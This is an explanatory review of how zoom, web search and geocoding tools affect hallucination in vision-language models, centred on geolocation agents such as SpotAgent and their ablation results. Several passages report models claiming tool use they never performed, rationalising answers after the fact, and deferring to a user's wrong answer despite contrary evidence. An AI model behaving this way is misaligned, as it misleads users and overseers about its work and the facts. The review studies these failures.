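# Do Tools Make Vision-Language Models More Truthful About Images? Evidence from Zoom, Web Search and Geocoding

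## Visual claims, hallucination and the three tools

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents, identify plants and work out where a photo was taken. The answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain hallucinations, which are claims stated as fact that the image or the world does not support. Since 2025, developers have increasingly let their models call tools while writing an answer. Three of these tools matter most for photographs. A zoom tool enlarges part of the picture, a web search fetches text from the internet, and a geocoder turns place names into map coordinates. Whether tools reduce false statements depends on the kind of statement and on how researchers count the false ones.

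### From pixels to an answer

The language model inside a vision-language model works on tokens. A text token is a word or piece of a word, represented by a long list of numbers, and an image must be converted to the same form before the language model can use it. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes this conversion for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba on which several geolocation agents build. The software first resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. A neural network called the vision encoder then divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each square. A much smaller network, the merger, combines the lists for four neighbouring squares into one list, called a visual token, which is the same length as the list for a text token. The visual tokens enter the language model's context alongside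 the text tokens, and the model uses both as it writes its answer one token at a time (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

*VTCBench* (2025) counts 1,024 tokens for an image of 896 by 896 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL. Google's Gemma 3 compresses the image further, averaging 4,096 patches into 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token then represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which can contain a distant shop sign and part of the wall. A token may still retain a good deal of detail, and designers try to preserve more. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes passing features from several layers of the encoder into the language model. But when the language model starts to write, it has no access to details the encoder didn't retain.

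The other source of an answer is parametric knowledge, which is what the model knows from training alone. Qwen2.5-VL's training corpus of about four trillion tokens includes material for identifying landmarks, celebrities, plants and animals, so the model can name the Eiffel Tower without looking anything up. An answer can draw on both sources, and its text doesn't show which one supplied a given word. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) identifies language dominance as the most common cause of hallucination in these models. The model attends too little to the image, and expectations learned from text override the visual signal. For example, it may read a blurred sign above a French bread shop as "Boulangerie" because most such signs have that word on them, regardless of the letters on this one.

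### Three kinds of visual claim

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a narrow street with a shopfront and writes that the sign reads "Maison Perrin", that this is Lyon, and that the shop closed in 2019. Each of these is a visual claim, meaning a statement about what an image shows, or about the world based on what the image shows. A person checking the three claims would have to look in three different places.

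A claim about the sign's wording is a visible claim, which anyone with the photograph can check. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, built a dataset of 20,000 annotated answers about images and sorted the errors into inventions, mischaracterisations, misreadings and miscounts, with a small category for other errors. Reporting "SHOP" where the sign has "STOP" is a misreading, while reporting a second sign where there is only a wall is an invention. Models can also invent details when reading maps. *ALIGN* (2025), a study of a system for locating traffic accidents, records cases in which the model cited labels that were not on the map.

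"This is Lyon" is an inferred claim, because it relies on general knowledge to connect clues in the image with a place. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected explanations from champion players of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr. In one example, short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap point to Austria or the former Yugoslavia. Such an inference can fail because the bollards are not there, or because another country also uses that design. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to accept "a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but to mark "a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the beach could be any tropical beach. The annotators were judging whether the image supports the claim, so the label applies even if the beach is in Thailand. Models also make false claims fairly often. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation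 and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that mistook the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, presumably because of the glass pyramid in its courtyard.

The claim that the shop closed in 2019 is a background claim, meaning that it is about something in the picture but can't be checked by looking at the picture. Lowered shutters would show only that the shop was shut at that moment. Mickus and colleagues count a factual statement as a hallucination if nobody can verify it from the image, even if it is correct. That is reasonable for a model that has only the image, but too strict for a model with web search, because a correct statement based on a newspaper report would count as a hallucination. Chen and colleagues define hallucination more widely, as any inconsistency with the input or with established knowledge of the world. The definition at the start of this section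 follows theirs in considering both, and it covers only claims stated as fact. Mickus and colleagues also exempt expressions of doubt such as "it looks like", although they still ask annotators whether the image supports the underlying claim.

Chen and colleagues call an error against the image a faithfulness hallucination and an error against the world a factuality hallucination. *INFACT* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that watch video, based on the evidence needed to check a claim. Other papers use different terms. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) uses "modality-conflicting" and "fact-conflicting", and Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, discusses a related pair, intrinsic and extrinsic, for text-only models. A model can make either error without the other. Suppose a photograph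 from 2018 shows a shop with an "Open" card in the window. A model that tells someone today that the shop is open is faithful to the picture but wrong about the world. A model can also correctly conclude that a photograph shows Lyon but base that conclusion on a hallucinated road sign.

Grounding means basing a claim on evidence that someone else can inspect, such as a region of the image or a web page. Researchers can measure it for visible objects. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model with a reward that multiplies two quantities. The first is an object detector's average confidence that the things mentioned in the model's reasoning appear in the image. The second is the overlap between those things and the things in a reference explanation, computed as the number in both lists divided by the number in either.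 Suppose the reasoning mentions a shopfront, a tram and a palm tree, and the detector returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.6. If the reference explanation mentions the shopfront, the tram and a bollard, the lists share two things out of four, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The palm tree lowers both quantities. However, a detector cannot confirm that trams of this type run in Lyon, and a well-grounded claim can still be false, for example when the web page it relies on describes another shop of the same name.

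### The reason-act loop and its tools

A model without tools may write out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning draws only on the visual tokens and parametric knowledge. In a reason-act loop, the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it answers. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2022 as ReAct. In 2023, MM-REACT brought it to images by having a language model call specialised vision models, and ViperGPT had a model write short programs to answer questions about a picture. According to *GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the turning point was OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025 and could crop, zoom and rotate an image while reasoning. Open imitations followed within months.

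*SpotAgent* (Jia, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the full loop for an agent that works out where photographs were taken. The model receives the photograph, the question and a list of tools. Before each call, it must write down what evidence it has observed, what is still missing and why it needs the tool. It then writes the call as structured text, giving the tool's name and parameters. An external program runs the call and appends the result to the conversation, and the model continues with the full history available. After at most six tool calls, it must give a country, city, latitude and longitude. The instructions always require valid numbers, so the model is not allowed to decline to answer.

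A model without tools produces reasoning r from the image I, and then an answer y from both, with probability P(r | I) · P(y | r, I). The agent produces its answer with probability P(y | h), where the history h = (I, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …) contains the image, each action a and the observation o it returned. The model wrote everything in the history except the image and the observations.

The zoom tool takes the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners of a box and returns the part of the image inside it, enlarged. The encoder can then use more tokens to represent that region, although enlarging it adds no information. A sign of 112 by 28 pixels fills about four tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. If the tool returns the same region at four times the width and height, the sign fills 64.

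Web search takes a text query and returns text. In GeoVista, the model gets up to ten sources with their URLs. In SpotAgent, it gets titles, short extracts and URLs in a fixed format. The search engine receives only the model's description of what seems to be in the photograph, not the photograph itself, so if the model misreads a sign, the error goes into the query.

Geocoding takes a place name or street address and returns candidate coordinates. SpotAgent's geocoding tool gets these from Google Maps, along with a confidence score that measures how well the text matches a place on the map. A geocoder returns correct coordinates for Lyon whether or not the photograph shows Lyon. GeoVista's model has no geocoding tool. Instead, Wang and colleagues geocode the written address in the model's answer when they score it.

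One of Jia and colleagues' training examples uses all three tools to locate a photograph of a city street. The model first lists a yellow bus, glass advertising panels and textured paving, and concludes that this is probably China. It zooms in and finds a fragment of text, "P1.CN", which it takes as confirmation. It then searches the web for Beijing's yellow buses and finds pages that fit. Finally, it searches for the coordinates of Wangfujing, a shopping district in central Beijing, and answers with a point there. Nothing in the recorded steps connects the street in the photograph with Wangfujing. Jia and colleagues' filter still kept the example, because every tool call had worked and the answer was within 5 km of the true location, a radius that covers much of the old city.

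A run's trajectory is the full record of its thoughts, tool calls, results and final answer. Researchers need it because a model's account of what it did can also be false. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) found that many leading reasoning models described web searches or other tool use in their reasoning when they had no access to tools. A statement such as "I enlarged the sign and looked up the name" can therefore be verified only against the log of executed calls.

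### Why location became the main test

Counting true and false statements about images requires knowing the truth, which nobody has recorded for most statements. Mickus and colleagues recruited about a dozen annotators for each of four languages and collected three judgments on every answer. GPS coordinates in a photograph's file record where it was taken, so a computer can automatically check any guess about the location. Working out where a photograph was taken also has practical uses. Talreja and colleagues recall Frederick Cook, who claimed the first ascent of Denali in 1906 and offered a summit photograph that later investigators traced to another mountain. Investigative journalists still trace photographs to their locations, and computer scientists have published automatic methods for doing so since 2008.

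Geolocation also suits the study of tools because locating an unfamiliar street takes both careful looking, to find clues, and a search, to confirm or correct the guess they suggest. Wang and colleagues chose it for this reason. Earlier work on tool use with images had concentrated on cropping and other manipulation of the picture, which left the model dependent on its parametric knowledge for everything else. Wang and colleagues removed close-ups of food and similar pictures from their test because these contain no clues. They also removed famous landmarks, because a model has probably seen them many times in training and needs no tools to place them.

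The usual measure of error is the great-circle distance, the length of the shortest path between two points along the surface of a sphere. If the guess has latitude φ₁ and longitude λ₁, and the true location φ₂ and λ₂, then

d = R · arccos( sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos(λ₁ − λ₂) ),

where R is the Earth's mean radius, about 6,371 km. Jia and colleagues use this form. Wang and colleagues use the haversine formula, which gives the same distance and behaves better numerically when the points are close together. Accuracy within a distance D is then the share of test images for which d is no greater than D. By convention researchers report it at five thresholds: 1 km (street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent).

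The names in brackets are labels for radii and don't take borders into account. If the photograph comes from Lyon and the model answers Paris, about 390 km away, the answer fails at the first three thresholds and passes at 750 km. If the model answers Geneva, about 110 km away, it passes at the "region" level even though Geneva is in the wrong country. Wang and colleagues also score answers by the names of the country, province and city, which gives Paris credit for the country and Geneva no credit. Two studies using different scales can therefore rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

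Researchers measure what a tool contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove the tool, test the system again on the same images and compare the scores. Jia and colleagues ran ablations on SpotAgent's tools. The difference in accuracy estimates how much the removed tool helps that particular agent, given the tools that remain. A geocoder, for example, may add little if the model can already find coordinates by searching the web.

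### What a distance score leaves out

Ablations and comparisons of this kind mostly report distance scores, which penalize wrong locations but not the false statements a model makes while working out a location. If a model locates a photograph within 1 km but supports its answer with a street sign that does not exist, the invented sign does not lower its score.

Talreja and colleagues measured how far a model's accuracy in locating a scene can diverge from the quality of its explanation. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes. A language model compared the models' explanations with the experts', point by point, and combined precision (how well the model's points matched the expert's) and recall (how many of the expert's points the model covered) into an F1 score out of 100. The experts averaged only 57 against one another,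 because two experts seldom pick exactly the same clues. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91.2% of the scenes and scored 43. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B named the right country for 64.4% and scored 22. As a baseline, Talreja and colleagues gave a language model the city and country but no image and had it make up an explanation. These explanations scored 18.

An explanation loses points for invented details, but also for omitting what the expert noticed or dwelling on true but uninformative details. The judge saw only text, not the photograph, and its scores for individual explanations differed from those of human graders by about 12 points on average. But these limitations do not easily explain why the small models scored so close to the no-image baseline. Talreja and colleagues also read the low-scoring explanations and found that the models tended to state the location first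 and then rationalise it. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which used the same benchmark, reports the same pattern in models built specially for geolocation and calls it "right-answer-wrong-logic".

Uppaal and colleagues suggest that this can happen because the internal features a model computes from an image may lead straight to an answer, by association or habit, while the written reasoning is a justification that plays no part in producing it. They separated the sentences in which a model describes the image from those in which it draws conclusions, and had a second model judge whether each description was faithful. On one multiple-choice test of perception, 8.4% of the descriptive sentences from a model called ThinkLite-VL were unfaithful, and it answered 35.0% of the questions correctly. They then had a checker flag unfaithful sentences for rewriting.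 With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the checker, the unfaithful share fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the unfaithful share fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. A three-point drop on a single test could be chance, but the answers did not improve even though the descriptions became much more truthful.

Models also make the opposite error, reading an image accurately but getting the location wrong. Jia and colleagues show their model, working without tools, correctly reading a business name in a street scene and then giving plausible but wrong coordinates. Web search does not remove the problem. In a case from *Where on Earth?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the important visual elements and made reasonable assumptions about them, but stopped searching too early and never found the coordinates.

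## Why tools should help, and what makes a check a real one

A model without tools may fail to make out a small sign, not know a fact it needs, or name the right place but give the wrong coordinates. Zooming, web search and geocoding each address one of these problems, so a model with all three should make fewer errors. But a tool can return correct information without testing the claim the model is about to make.

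### What a zoom adds

Large images take up many tokens, so most systems shrink them before the encoder processes them. Wang and colleagues stored GeoVista's street panoramas at 4096 by 2048 pixels, about 8.4 million pixels, and limited the model's first view to 2 million. This roughly halves the width and height, to about 2000 by 1000 pixels. A sign 60 pixels wide in the panorama is only about 30 pixels wide in that view, slightly more than the width of one visual token in Qwen2.5-VL. The zoom tool crops the original image, where the sign is still 60 pixels wide.

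Commercial services have their own limits. Under the rules set out in *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), a recent Claude model would receive the same sign at about 38 pixels wide, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol would by default receive the whole panorama at full size. Vohra and Xu also tested how small text can be before models fail to read it, using random five-character codes printed on plain backgrounds. On the smallest background, the seven models read half the codes when the capitals were between about 4 and 6 pixels tall. If the letters on the sign were 7 pixels tall in the panorama, the models could probably read them there. In the reduced version the letters would be 3.4 pixels tall, which is too small even for clean black print.

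Some models answer confidently even when they need a closer view to get the answer right. Vohra and Xu looked at questions about real photographs that a model got wrong from the full picture but right from enlarged sections. On the full picture, two Gemini models stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in their wrong answers in 43% to 48% of these cases, compared with 5% to 9% for two Claude models.

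Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, give a formula for the number of tokens that an object spans on each side:

S = m · s / t,

where m is the object's size in original pixels, s is the scale at which the model receives the image, and t is the width of a token in pixels. For the sign, S is 60 × 0.49 / 28, or about 1.05. In a crop at the original scale it is 2.1, and enlarging the crop raises it further. Shi and colleagues recommend at least 1.5, because every model they tested found half the objects at a lower value than that. They also prove that enlarging an image after it has been shrunk, or drawing marks on it, adds no information about the objects in it. A crop from the original can add some.

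In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) found that restoring lost pixels is usually the smaller part of a zoom's benefit. They collected 2,753 questions that three open models got wrong from the full image and right after a zoom on the correct region. They then varied only the second look, in which the model got either its existing visual tokens for the region again, the region without its surroundings, an enlargement of the pixels it had already received, or the original pixels. As a control, they did the same with a random region of equal size.

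When the first view had a seventeenth of the original pixels, enlarging what the model had already received fixed 47% to 73% of the failures, while enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%. When the first view had about a quarter of the pixels, as in GeoVista's panoramas, only 12% to 23% of the failures required the original pixels, depending on the test. Reading text required the original pixels most often. With a seventeenth of the pixels in the first view, half of the failures on a test of reading text in photographs required the originals, compared with 23% on a test of small objects.

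The extra tokens let the language model use detail that was present but too compressed, so zooming may help even when the photograph hasn't been shrunk. Zooming can't recover letters that the camera failed to resolve, and it has to cover the right region. Ge and colleagues supplied the correct region. When the models chose a region from the heavily reduced image, their boxes covered the target in only 19% to 62% of questions.

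### What search and geocoding add

Search helps when the model can detect a visual clue but lacks the facts to interpret it. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a model had to locate a photograph of football supporters running onto a pitch. Without tools, it recognised the scene but not the teams, and gave the wrong location. With tools, it zoomed in on an amber-and-black striped shirt, searched for the colours and identified a 2007 match between Wrexham and Boston United. It then looked up the home team's stadium.

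A text query, though, leaves out much of what the picture contains. *LocationAgent* (2026) reports that an agent restricted to text search issued queries such as "cities with supertall skyscrapers", which fit many places. The agent named the right city less often than the underlying model did without tools, partly because its instructions prohibited any answer without retrieved evidence, including guesses that would have been right. Even a precise query returns both good and bad pages. *REVERSE* (2026), which describes another geolocation agent, notes that only some of the ranked results are reliable evidence, and its agent must label the results before it continues.

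A geocoder helps more narrowly, by supplying accurate coordinates for a place the model has already named. If the model names the right railway station but remembers its coordinates 3 km off, the geocoder corrects the error. It can't correct the answer if the model has named the wrong station. Jia and colleagues' model, SpotAgent, used only the geocoder in 59% of its runs on Im2GPS3k, a standard test set of about 3,000 Flickr photographs. In those runs it chose the place from the image and its parametric knowledge alone, with no tool result to check the choice against.

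A geocoder can also occasionally test a guess. Suppose the model guesses Lyon, reads a street name off a sign in the picture, and searches for that street in Lyon. If the geocoder finds no such street, that is evidence against Lyon or against the model's reading of the sign. The geocoder serves here as a searchable list of streets, and the evidence comes from the street name in the picture.

### What the formula leaves open

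An agent gives an answer y with probability P(y | h), where the history h contains the image I, the model's own reasoning and the tool results. A tool result can add a fact that neither the image nor the model's training supplied. Longer reasoning alone can't, though it may help the model make better use of the information it already has, much as enlarging the image does.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, express the value of a tool result as mutual information:

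I(p ; e | I, E),

where p is the true location, e is the new piece of evidence, and E is the evidence collected so far (the I outside the bracket stands for mutual information, and the one inside for the image). The quantity measures how much e reduces uncertainty about p on average. It is zero if e would have been equally likely wherever the photograph was taken, as with the coordinates of a town that the model has already named. A history may contain a dozen such results and still say nothing about the location.

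P(y | h) doesn't require the results in h to be relevant or true. The history can include a page about another shop called Maison Perrin, or an incorrect directory entry. A perfect reasoner that knew how reliable each source was would lose nothing on average by reading more, because it could give bad pages no weight. Language models don't reliably ignore bad pages. Jiang and colleagues describe a blurred storefront for which a search returns similar businesses in several cities. The model may use one of those results to choose a plausible location that doesn't fit the rest of the picture.

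### Two searches for the same town

An invented example shows how much two searches can differ. Suppose a photograph shows a bakery, and from the style of the street the model gives town A a probability of 30%. It searches for "traditional bakery town A" and finds a page that fits the picture. Most towns in the region have a traditional bakery, so suppose that such a page would turn up 90% of the time if the photograph was taken in A and 80% of the time if it was taken elsewhere. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

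P(A | match) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%.

Now suppose the model instead reads a phone number off the bakery's sign and searches for the number without naming a town. If the photograph was taken in A, a directory lists the number for a bakery there 80% of the time, since some shops aren't listed. If it was taken elsewhere, this happens only 1% of the time, because of an outdated listing or a misread digit. Then

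P(A | match) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.247 ≈ 97%.

| Search (invented figures) | Match if A is right | Match if A is wrong | Probability of A after a match | Probability of A after no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Traditional bakery town A" | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Phone number from the sign | 80% | 1% | 97% | 8% |

When A is right, the bakery search finds a matching page more often than the phone search does, but it is much weaker evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the chance of a match if A is right divided by the chance if A is wrong, which is 1.125 for the bakery search and 80 for the phone search. The two searches can look much the same in a trajectory, because in both the model makes a guess, runs a search, finds a page that agrees and reports that the search confirmed the guess. One of Jia and colleagues' published runs follows this pattern,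 with the query "Disneyland Resort parade animals" for a photograph of a parade. The guess was right, but other Disney parks also hold parades.

### Four conditions for a real check

The calculation for the phone number assumes that the model read the number correctly, that the search could have failed, that the directory entry did not depend on the model's guess, and that the answer would have changed if the number had belonged to a shop in another town.

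Misreading the number is most harmful when the model's guess influences what it reads. Suppose the last digits are blurred, and the model fills them in from a listing it has already found for a bakery in A. A match might then occur 30% of the time even when A is wrong, and the probability of A after a match would be 53% instead of 97%. Random misreadings are less likely to produce a false match, because a wrong number seldom belongs to a bakery in A, but they make a failed search less informative. If the model misreads the number at random half the time, the probability of A after no match is about 20%, compared with 8% in the table. A clear view of the sign therefore makes the later search more informative.

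A search also has to have a good chance of failing when the guess is wrong. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and had them propose other triples to discover it. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and learns little. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would also get a yes, which would show that the guess is too narrow. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (*Failing to Falsify*, 2026) gave a version of this game to eleven language models, and all of them proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. Among the models that reason at length before answering, prompts to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the share of rules discovered from 42% to 56% on average.

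Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test that fits the guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower than the guess. A search that names the guess can also refute it. If the bakery photograph includes a red tram, searching for the colour of the trams in town A is a good test, because a page showing that A has only blue trams would count heavily against A. A query that names the guess is weak only if the result would probably look the same for other towns.

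The source must also be independent of the guess and of the other sources. If ten pages were independent and each as strong as the bakery page, together they would raise the probability of A from 30% to 58%. If all ten copy one directory entry, the probability stays at 33%. An accurate, independent page may still be about something else. The agent in *WorldFact-Bench* (2026) has to confirm that a source matches the entity, the attribute and the context before comparing it with the picture. For the invented claim that Maison Perrin in Lyon closed in 2019, the page would have to be about this Maison Perrin, about its closure rather than a change of owner, and recent enough to cover any reopening.

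Finally, the model has to change its answer when the result contradicts it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with text questions about fictional people and events, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 percentage points for six of the nine models compared, while three Claude models showed no detectable loss.

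The six models went wrong at different stages. When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol retrieved documents supporting the right answer much less often. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved them but opened fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly opened them but still made more errors. MiniMax repeated the user's wrong answer in about 45% of the runs where it had opened a document contradicting that answer. Deference may partly explain these failures, since the wrong answer came from the user and not from the model's own reading of a picture.

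Telling models to search for evidence against their leading answer had uneven effects. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened contrary documents hardly more often. MiniMax opened them more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Finding contrary evidence and acting on it are therefore separate problems. Jiang and colleagues address the second problem with explicit rules. Their system labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or refining a candidate location, and it removes a candidate after a severe contradiction, however confident the model was. The rule can't help if the system fails to recognise the contradiction.

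### Claims that no web page can settle

A web page can establish what a shop is called, where it stands and when it closed, but not what a particular photograph shows. The image contains the evidence for visible claims, such as how many people are waiting at the tram stop, whether the door is green and what the sign said when someone took the picture. A directory can still help indirectly. If the model reads the sign as "Maison Perrin" but the directory lists a "Maison Perret" on that street and no "Maison Perrin", the model has a reason to zoom in on the sign again. But if the model replaces its reading with the name in the directory, it is reporting what the sign should say, which may differ from what the photograph shows because shops change their names.

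Looking at the picture again is the only direct check on such claims, and it may not be fully independent. The same model that misread the sign now reads the enlarged version, with its earlier reading still in the history. If it read a blur as "Boulangerie" because it expected that word, it may make the same mistake again, although clearer letters should make that less likely.

Some claims have no evidence in the image or on the web, such as claims about why a stranger in the background is frowning, or whether a shuttered shop had closed for lunch on an unrecorded date. A photograph of an ordinary tropical beach may have no details specific enough for a text search.

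## Removing tools one at a time from a geolocation agent

Jia and colleagues reported SpotAgent's accuracy on the Im2GPS3k photographs for all seven combinations of one or more of its three tools, but not for the agent without tools. In these results, adding the geocoder puts more answers within 1 km of the correct location, but it also puts more on the wrong continent unless both other tools are present. Without a score for the agent with no tools, it is hard to say how much the tools add to what training had already achieved.

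### How SpotAgent learned to use its tools

SpotAgent is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Jia and colleagues, of Peking University and the Chinese company StepFun, trained it in three stages. In the first, they trained the model to give the coordinates of about 200,000 geotagged Flickr photographs without using tools.

The next stage, called the agentic cold start, taught the model to call tools by imitating examples from two commercial models. GPT-5 described each photograph, and Claude 4 Opus used the descriptions to plan the steps and call the tools. From about 20,000 recorded runs, Jia and colleagues kept about 6,000 in which every tool call had worked and the answer was within 5 km of the true location. SpotAgent learned to reproduce the thoughts and tool calls in these runs, but not the text the tools returned. Without this stage,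 the model hardly ever called a tool, and when it tried, it often got the format wrong. One of these failures was the run that placed a street in Wangfujing without any evidence for that district.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. Jia and colleagues switched the tools off for this stage. The score, or reward, depended on the distance d in kilometres between the answer and the true location:

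R(d) = 1, if d < 1

R(d) = 1 − (0.25 / 24)(d − 1), if 1 ≤ d < 25

R(d) = 0.75 − (0.55 / 175)(d − 25), if 25 ≤ d < 200

R(d) = 0, if d ≥ 200

For a photograph of Lyon, an answer within 1 km earns the full reward of 1, and Geneva, about 110 km away, earns about 0.48. Paris and Sydney both earn nothing. This is an outcome reward, meaning it depends only on the final answer, not on the steps that led to it.

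During this stage the model answers each photograph eight times, and the training method compares each reward with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every A is zero and the photograph teaches the model nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore chose photographs that the model from the first stage located correctly in some of eight attempts but not in all of them. At the 1 km threshold, only 11% of the photographs met this condition, because the model failed all eight times on 87% of them. At 750 km, 44% did. The selection made little difference to the final agent, whose accuracy was 0.3 points higher within 1 km and 1.0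 point higher within 2,500 km than with randomly chosen photographs.

SpotAgent therefore learned its tool use mainly from the 6,000 runs it imitated, and reinforcement learning directly improved its ability to locate photographs without tools. Jia and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with tools to future work.

### Seven sets of tools

The ablation gives the percentage of Im2GPS3k photographs that SpotAgent placed within each distance of the true location.

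| Tools available | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 12.58 | 38.10 | 54.75 | 70.80 | 82.35 |
| Zoom | 11.53 | 36.93 | 54.22 | 71.13 | 83.74 |
| Geocoding | 12.10 | 37.03 | 52.31 | 68.77 | 80.62 |
| Search and zoom | 12.97 | 38.82 | 56.30 | 71.88 | 82.88 |
| Geocoding and zoom | 13.68 | 38.07 | 52.49 | 67.00 | 78.11 |
| Search and geocoding | 13.65 | 38.47 | 54.09 | 69.10 | 80.25 |
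| All three | 14.12 | 40.36 | 57.80 | 73.43 | 85.75 |

The agent scores highest at every distance when it has all its tools, and Jia and colleagues conclude that its ability to combine them is fundamental to precise geolocation. However, some of the gaps are small, and the paper gives no error bars. The choice of photographs typically shifts a score by about one standard error, which is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of photographs. With about 3,000 photographs, this is 0.6 points for a score of 14% and 0.9 points for a score near 50%.

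The standard error of a difference between two rows is larger, about 0.9 points at 1 km and 1.3 points at 200 km if the errors in the two rows are unrelated. Both rows use the same photographs, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower. At 1 km, the full toolset leads geocoding with zoom by 0.44 points, or about 13 photographs, which could easily be chance. At 2,500 km, geocoding with zoom trails zoom alone by 5.63 points, or about 170 photographs, which is very unlikely to be chance.

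Subtracting one row from another gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a tool joins those already available:

| Tool added | Tools already there | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geocoding | Zoom | +2.15 | +1.14 | −1.73 | −4.13 | −5.63 |
| Geocoding | Search | +1.07 | +0.37 | −0.66 | −1.70 | −2.10 |
| Geocoding | Search and zoom | +1.15 | +1.54 | +1.50 | +1.55 | +2.87 |
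| Search | Zoom | +1.44 | +1.89 | +2.08 | +0.75 | −0.86 |
| Search | Geocoding | +1.55 | +1.44 | +1.78 | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| Search | Geocoding and zoom | +0.44 | +2.29 | +5.31 | +6.43 | +7.64 |
| Zoom | Search | +0.39 | +0.72 | +1.55 | +1.08 | +0.53 |
| Zoom | Geocoding | +1.58 | +1.04 | +0.18 | −1.77 | −2.51 |
| Zoom | Search and geocoding | +0.47 | +1.89 | +3.71 | +4.33 | +5.50 |

Geocoding raises accuracy within 1 km in all three comparisons, but its effect at longer distances depends on which other tools the agent has. Adding geocoding to zoom alone raises accuracy within 1 km from 11.53% to 13.68%, the best score of any pair of tools, but lowers accuracy within 2,500 km from 83.74% to 78.11%, the worst score in the ablation. The agent places about 65 more photographs within 1 km and about 170 fewer within 2,500 km.

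Adding search to zoom and geocoding raises accuracy within 2,500 km again, to 85.75%. Adding search to geocoding without zoom barely changes the score (80.62% and 80.25%). Zoom and search may depend on each other here, because zooming makes a sign legible and the agent can then search for the words on it to find the location. Without a legible name, the agent can search only for general features of the scene, as the agent in *LocationAgent* did when it had only text search.

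Jia and colleagues also repeated the full-toolset test with YDC as the search provider instead of Tavily, which they used for the main results. Accuracy within 1 km was slightly higher, at 14.41% according to their table and 14.62% according to their text. Accuracy within 2,500 km was 83.53%, 2.2 points lower than with Tavily but 5.4 points higher than with no search. The recovery from 78% therefore occurs with both providers, but the full toolset leads at every distance only with Tavily. With YDC, it scores slightly lower than zoom alone at 2,500 km.

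### Precise coordinates for the wrong place

A geocoder has an advantage at short distances because it looks up a place's coordinates, so the model doesn't have to supply them itself. *Plan2Map* (2026) tests systems that reconstruct site boundaries from planning records. An agent that looked up place names in a British mapping database had a median error of 176 metres, compared with 522 metres when Gemini 3 Flash gave coordinates directly. Planning records tend to name the site, so most of the remaining work is converting that name into coordinates.

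More precise coordinates can raise accuracy within 1 km without any improvement in recognising places. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) describes geolocation systems that represent each location as a list of numbers and then decode the list into coordinates. One existing decoder, GeoCLIP's, was often off by about a kilometre. A numerical correction to this step alone raised accuracy within 1 km on Im2GPS3k from 5.6% to 17.3%, and changed accuracy at 25 km and above by at most 0.3 points. The gain of almost 12 points is several times the 2.6-point gap between SpotAgent's best and worst toolsets at 1 km.

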